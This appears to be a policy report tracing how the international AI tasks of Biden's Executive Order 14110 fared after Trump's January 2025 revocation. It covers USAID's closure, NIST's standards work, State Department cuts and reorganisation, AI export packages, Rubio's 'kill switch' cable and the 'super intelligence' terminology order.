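The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI was still looking for projects at the end of Biden's term. Turkey's Council of Higher Education put a poster for the partnership on its website. The poster said that the members had "announced plans to provide" the $100 million, and it invited expressions of interest by 31 January 2025, eleven days after Trump revoked the order.

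## The revocation of January 2025 and what became of each task

President Trump ended Section 11 on the day he took office. Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with Executive Order 14110 listed in a single line. In the statement of purpose, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Where the law allowed, the responsible agency was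 to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it, or to propose doing so.

Trump needed this second order because revocation only ended Biden's instructions. The standards plan, the Playbook and the Research Agenda remained published, and the American signature remained on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Withdrawing any of them would take a separate decision. State can also still discuss AI with other governments, and NIST can still work on standards, because neither needs an executive order on AI to do so.

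Trump set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results. He had also assigned an overlapping review to his domestic and economic policy directors in Executive Order 14148. Neither group of reviewers appears to have published its decisions on the Section 11 products. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, but Trump had specifically ordered that revision. The agencies' later actions are the best evidence of what became of the work abroad.

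### The two follow-up reports

Commerce and Homeland Security each still had to send the president a follow-up report, due 180 days after its plan. NIST repeated Commerce's promise in the standards plan, which it put online on 26 July 2024. That made the report due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order. If the 180 days are counted from the editorial board's approval on 25 July, the report was due on 21 January, still after the revocation.

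NIST had also promised a separate implementation plan describing what agencies would do over those 180 days. The promise was still on its website in 2026, but NIST does not appear to have published either document.

The completion date of the DHS infrastructure plan is not public, so its report may have been due before or after the revocation. There is no public record of this report either. By 22 January nobody was required to write either report, though officials could have delivered both early and in private.

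### Development: the aid freeze and the end of USAID

State and USAID had already finished the two documents that subsection (c) required, so the revocation itself had little effect on the development work. Cuts to foreign aid affected it more. On 20 January 2025, Trump also ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development assistance. His administration later cancelled most of USAID's programmes. The agency stopped delivering aid on 1 July 2025, and State took over the remaining programmes.

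The Playbook had no money of its own, so it depended heavily on aid officials choosing to use it. Okolo (2026) wrote in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* that USAID's closure had left many, if not all, of its digital development programmes without money. She described the Research Agenda as "non-operational", which presumably means nobody in government was organising or paying for work under it.

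The freeze began while the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI was still collecting expressions of interest. The State Department flyer inviting them is labeled "25 STATE 178", which looks like a diplomatic cable number. If so, State probably sent the invitation to its embassies in the first days of January 2025, less than three weeks before the change of president.

What happened to the replies is unclear, and there is no public list of projects the partnership chose. Okolo says in one passage that the partnership has an "unclear status" and in another calls it "inoperational". The freeze applied to State's share of the money, not to the companies' pledges, so Amazon or Google could have continued to give out cloud credits and training without the government.

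The revocation cannot explain all of the decline, because some of it began while Biden was still in office. According to Okolo, AI Connect, a State programme run with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had held no events since November 2024.

State still supports some AI work in poorer countries. In November 2025 it announced up to $150 million for Zipline, a Californian drone company, to expand AI-enabled deliveries of medical supplies in Africa. State pays by results, and the money depends on African governments signing $400 million in contracts. Okolo doubts that heavily indebted governments can afford them. She would prefer investment in African-owned companies that can build data centres and train people locally. Faster delivery of medicine could be a large benefit, but the project is much narrower than the Playbook's programme of local skills, datasets and regulation.

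### Standards: a new edition and continuing work

NIST reissued the standards plan on 29 April 2025 and described the changes as "minor editorial updates". The summary of the new edition reuses a paragraph from the 2024 text almost word for word, including the credit to State and USAID for their contributions. But it omits the opening words, which said Commerce had written the plan "in accordance with Section 11(b)" of Biden's order. It also omits a reference to discussions with the AI Safety Institute's consortium of companies and researchers.

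These omissions removed the plan's connection to Biden without rejecting its contents. NIST also kept the 2024 edition's web page online, including its references to the revoked order. The reviewers would probably have wanted more than an edit if they had considered the plan a serious obstacle to American dominance in AI.

NIST was still using the plan's three tiers of priorities in March 2026, when it presented *The International AI Standards Landscape*. It listed its contributions to 15 standards projects or series, nearly all in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The projects include standards on red-teaming, the security of AI systems and a common format for reporting AI incidents, for which NIST supplies the editor. Several of the projects match topics in the plan's top tier.

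NIST was also testing a faster way to start a standard, called the Zero Drafts project. Ordinarily, experts in a standards body write the text together from an early stage. Under the pilot, NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone interested and writes a draft. It then submits the draft to a standards body, whose members can still change it. By March 2026 NIST was working on two of the four topics it had first proposed. The project addresses the tension in the 2024 plan between speed and wide participation, but it is too early to know whether it will shorten the process.

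The work survived largely because standards are part of NIST's permanent mission, but its stated purpose changed. NIST now speaks of "global standards leadership" that combats adversaries' growing influence, and it invites American organisations to help form coalitions against "ill-founded work" in standards bodies. The 2024 plan put more weight on bringing in experts from poorer countries, and USAID no longer exists to help pay for their training.

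The Section 11 work depended on the AI Risk Management Framework, which also came under review. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*). NIST was still presenting version 1.0 of the framework in March 2026.

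### Diplomacy: from a common framework to chosen partners

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American signature from the Council of Europe's AI convention or sent it to the Senate. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Secretary of State to review, within 180 days, the treaties "to which the United States is a party", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Withdrawing the United States From and Ending Funding to Certain United Nations*. The United States was not a party to the convention, so the review did not clearly apply to it. Without ratification, the signature has little practical effect.

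In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition. A little over a year earlier, under Biden, the United States had led the drafting of the coalition's statement on governments' use of AI.

Commerce kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium, which had about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's six new task groups covers chemical and biological security. In May 2026 the centre also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, so the government was still testing for danger.

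The international network of institutes, which State and Commerce had launched in San Francisco, went through a similar change. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, but Britain became the coordinator.

The sharpest change came at the United Nations, where the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on AI in March 2024. In February 2025 it declined to sign a nonbinding declaration at the AI summit in Paris. That September, White House science director Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says no other country took that position. The United States also skipped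 the next day's launch of a UN forum on AI governance.

The administration argued that international bodies tend to produce burdensome rules, promote values that Americans may not share and give China influence over the outcome. It preferred to spread American practice by getting other countries to use American technology. CSIS objects that the American withdrawal left a gap in leadership that China seemed ready to fill. It also concedes that useful global rules are hard to make without the country that leads in the technology, which helps explain why Washington thought it could refuse to take part.

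The US boycott of the UN forum ended in July 2026, when the forum held its first full session in Geneva. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The country took part at working level, and through the White House rather than the State Department.

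State put more effort into Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for computer chips, AI and critical minerals. It launched the group in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. Ten more partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a joint statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

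On 1 July 2026 State invited applications for three agreements under Pax Silica, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Tanner and colleagues describe the planned project as a system for checking the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals so that they can move through ports faster, beginning with a pilot in Panama. The project is at least as concrete as anything State produced under subsection (a). But Biden had asked for a framework to manage AI's risks as well as use its benefits, and Pax Silica is mainly about securing supplies.

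### Infrastructure: no sign of the plan abroad

There is no public evidence that DHS or State kept promoting the April 2024 infrastructure guidelines overseas after the revocation. DHS never published its infrastructure plan, so it is also hard to tell how much the two departments had promoted them before then.

Domestic policy continued to address AI-related threats to critical infrastructure. The AI Action Plan recommended that DHS set up a centre for sharing information about these threats and give private operators continuing guidance on the weaknesses of AI systems. Ghavi and Katsuki do not mention any foreign element in these tasks. In June 2026 Trump told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse that would help infrastructure operators find and fix software flaws. This project was also largely domestic. Some cooperation with allies probably continued through ordinary cybersecurity contacts,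 but that would not show that anyone was carrying out the Section 11 plan.

### The cuts at State in July 2025

State meanwhile lost many of the people who had done this kind of work. On 11 July 2025 it dismissed between nine and eleven staff of its cyber bureau, according to three people who spoke to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. That is roughly a tenth of the bureau's 2024 positions. Five of those dismissed came from the eight-person team for bilateral and regional affairs, which handled the kind of contact with other governments that Biden had wanted to expand. State also reassigned the bureau's acting head, Jennifer Bachus.

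The department then divided up the bureau:

| Part of the bureau | Its work | Where State put it |
|---|---|---|
| International cyberspace security | Joint responses to cyberattacks; norms for state behaviour | New Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| Information and communications policy | Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
| Programmes | Foreign aid for cybersecurity | Stayed in the cyber bureau |
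| Strategy and communications | Planning and public messages | Staff of the under secretary for economic growth |
| Digital freedom | Human rights and internet freedom | Effectively closed; many staff moved to public diplomacy |

The cuts were deeper in the office of the technology envoy, where State dismissed all five civil servants. Some Foreign Service officers remained, but their future was unclear.

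Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical". He argued that security and digital policy depend on each other, so separate chains of command would lead to turf wars. Foreign governments and companies had also liked having one office to deal with. Other experts expected the United States to lose influence in the multilateral bodies where China was promoting its own technical standards. One person familiar with the bureau said that work had in effect "ground to a halt".

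State replied that the reorganisation would make the department more accountable, accessible and transparent. It said many of the offices it was closing were out of date, had drifted away from the job they were set up to do, or repeated work done elsewhere.

The complaint about duplication has some basis, since the work of the cyber bureau and the envoy's office overlapped. That would be a good reason to merge the two offices, but State cut staff from both and split the bureau. It had created the bureau only three years earlier to bring scattered cyber work into a single unit, as Love-Grayer told Congress in April 2025, and it did not explain why that reasoning no longer applied. However, the most alarming accounts came from anonymous staff in the week of the dismissals, and State organised two international summits within the following year.

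### Selling American AI

The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, gave State new tasks less than two weeks after the cuts. One task was to lead, with Commerce, American advocacy in diplomatic and standards bodies for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Formally, this gave State a larger role in standards work than it had under subsection (b).

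The other main task concerned exports. The plan called on Commerce and State to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, as MeriTalk reported. A full stack is everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day, giving Commerce 90 days to set up an export programme. The deadline was 21 October, and Commerce launched the programme that day, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

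Groups of companies propose packages, and Commerce reviews them with State, the Defense and Energy Departments, and the White House science office. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final choice. Successful applicants may get government advocacy, access to federal financing and faster review of their export licences. Another law firm, Mintz (2025), explained that State's ambassadors and Foreign Service officers then help promote American AI abroad. By July 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

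Okolo argues that exports alone will not give poorer countries the researchers, regulators and institutions they need to use AI well. She also finds it odd to ask the world to adopt American governance models when Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The programme could still help a country that wants working systems soon and has the money to buy them.

### The "kill switch" cable

American diplomats soon had to explain whether foreign customers could rely on the American AI they bought. On 12 June 2026 the administration moved to block foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and the company abruptly suspended access worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month. European politicians said this proved that Washington had a "kill switch" over essential technology.

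Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered in a 16 July cable to diplomats, described in Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026). He told them to say that "there is no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses, or asking for 30 days of testing before a release, is not a kill switch. The 30-day testing period was part of a voluntary arrangement that Trump had set up in June. Rubio did not mention Anthropic or the ban.

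He also told diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, by which he meant restrictions on American companies' market access, requirements to keep data or operations in the country, network fees, and local rules on matters such as content moderation. If governments wanted "AI sovereignty", diplomats were to say that American products were the best available and that building rival systems from scratch would waste time and resources.

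The State Department's fullest public case for this position is an essay by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. The department referred reporters to the essay when they asked about the cable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) argues that if dozens of countries copy the same technology for small markets, they will all end up with weak companies and outdated models. He cites 5G mobile networks, for which the United States had no major equipment manufacturer, so it bought equipment from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the network.

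Helberg is probably right that most countries cannot afford to build a leading AI model. But the 5G example also depends on suppliers who will not cut off their customers, which Europeans had come to doubt. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that he sympathised with the safety reasons for restricting Anthropic's models. But he thought State's pitch would be hard to sell because the administration had used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals. Rubio's phrase "narrow uses" fits the testing arrangement better than the June ban, after which customers everywhere lost access to two models.

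State's latest instructions on AI are about what to call it. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the term "artificial intelligence" made the technology sound fake and that US documents would call it "super intelligence". *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026) reported that an official in the State bureau responsible for UN missions told staff the same day to make the change in all documents and positions. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that by 20 October a cable had extended the rule to emails, speeches, websites and official titles across the department. Legal language and historical records are exempt.
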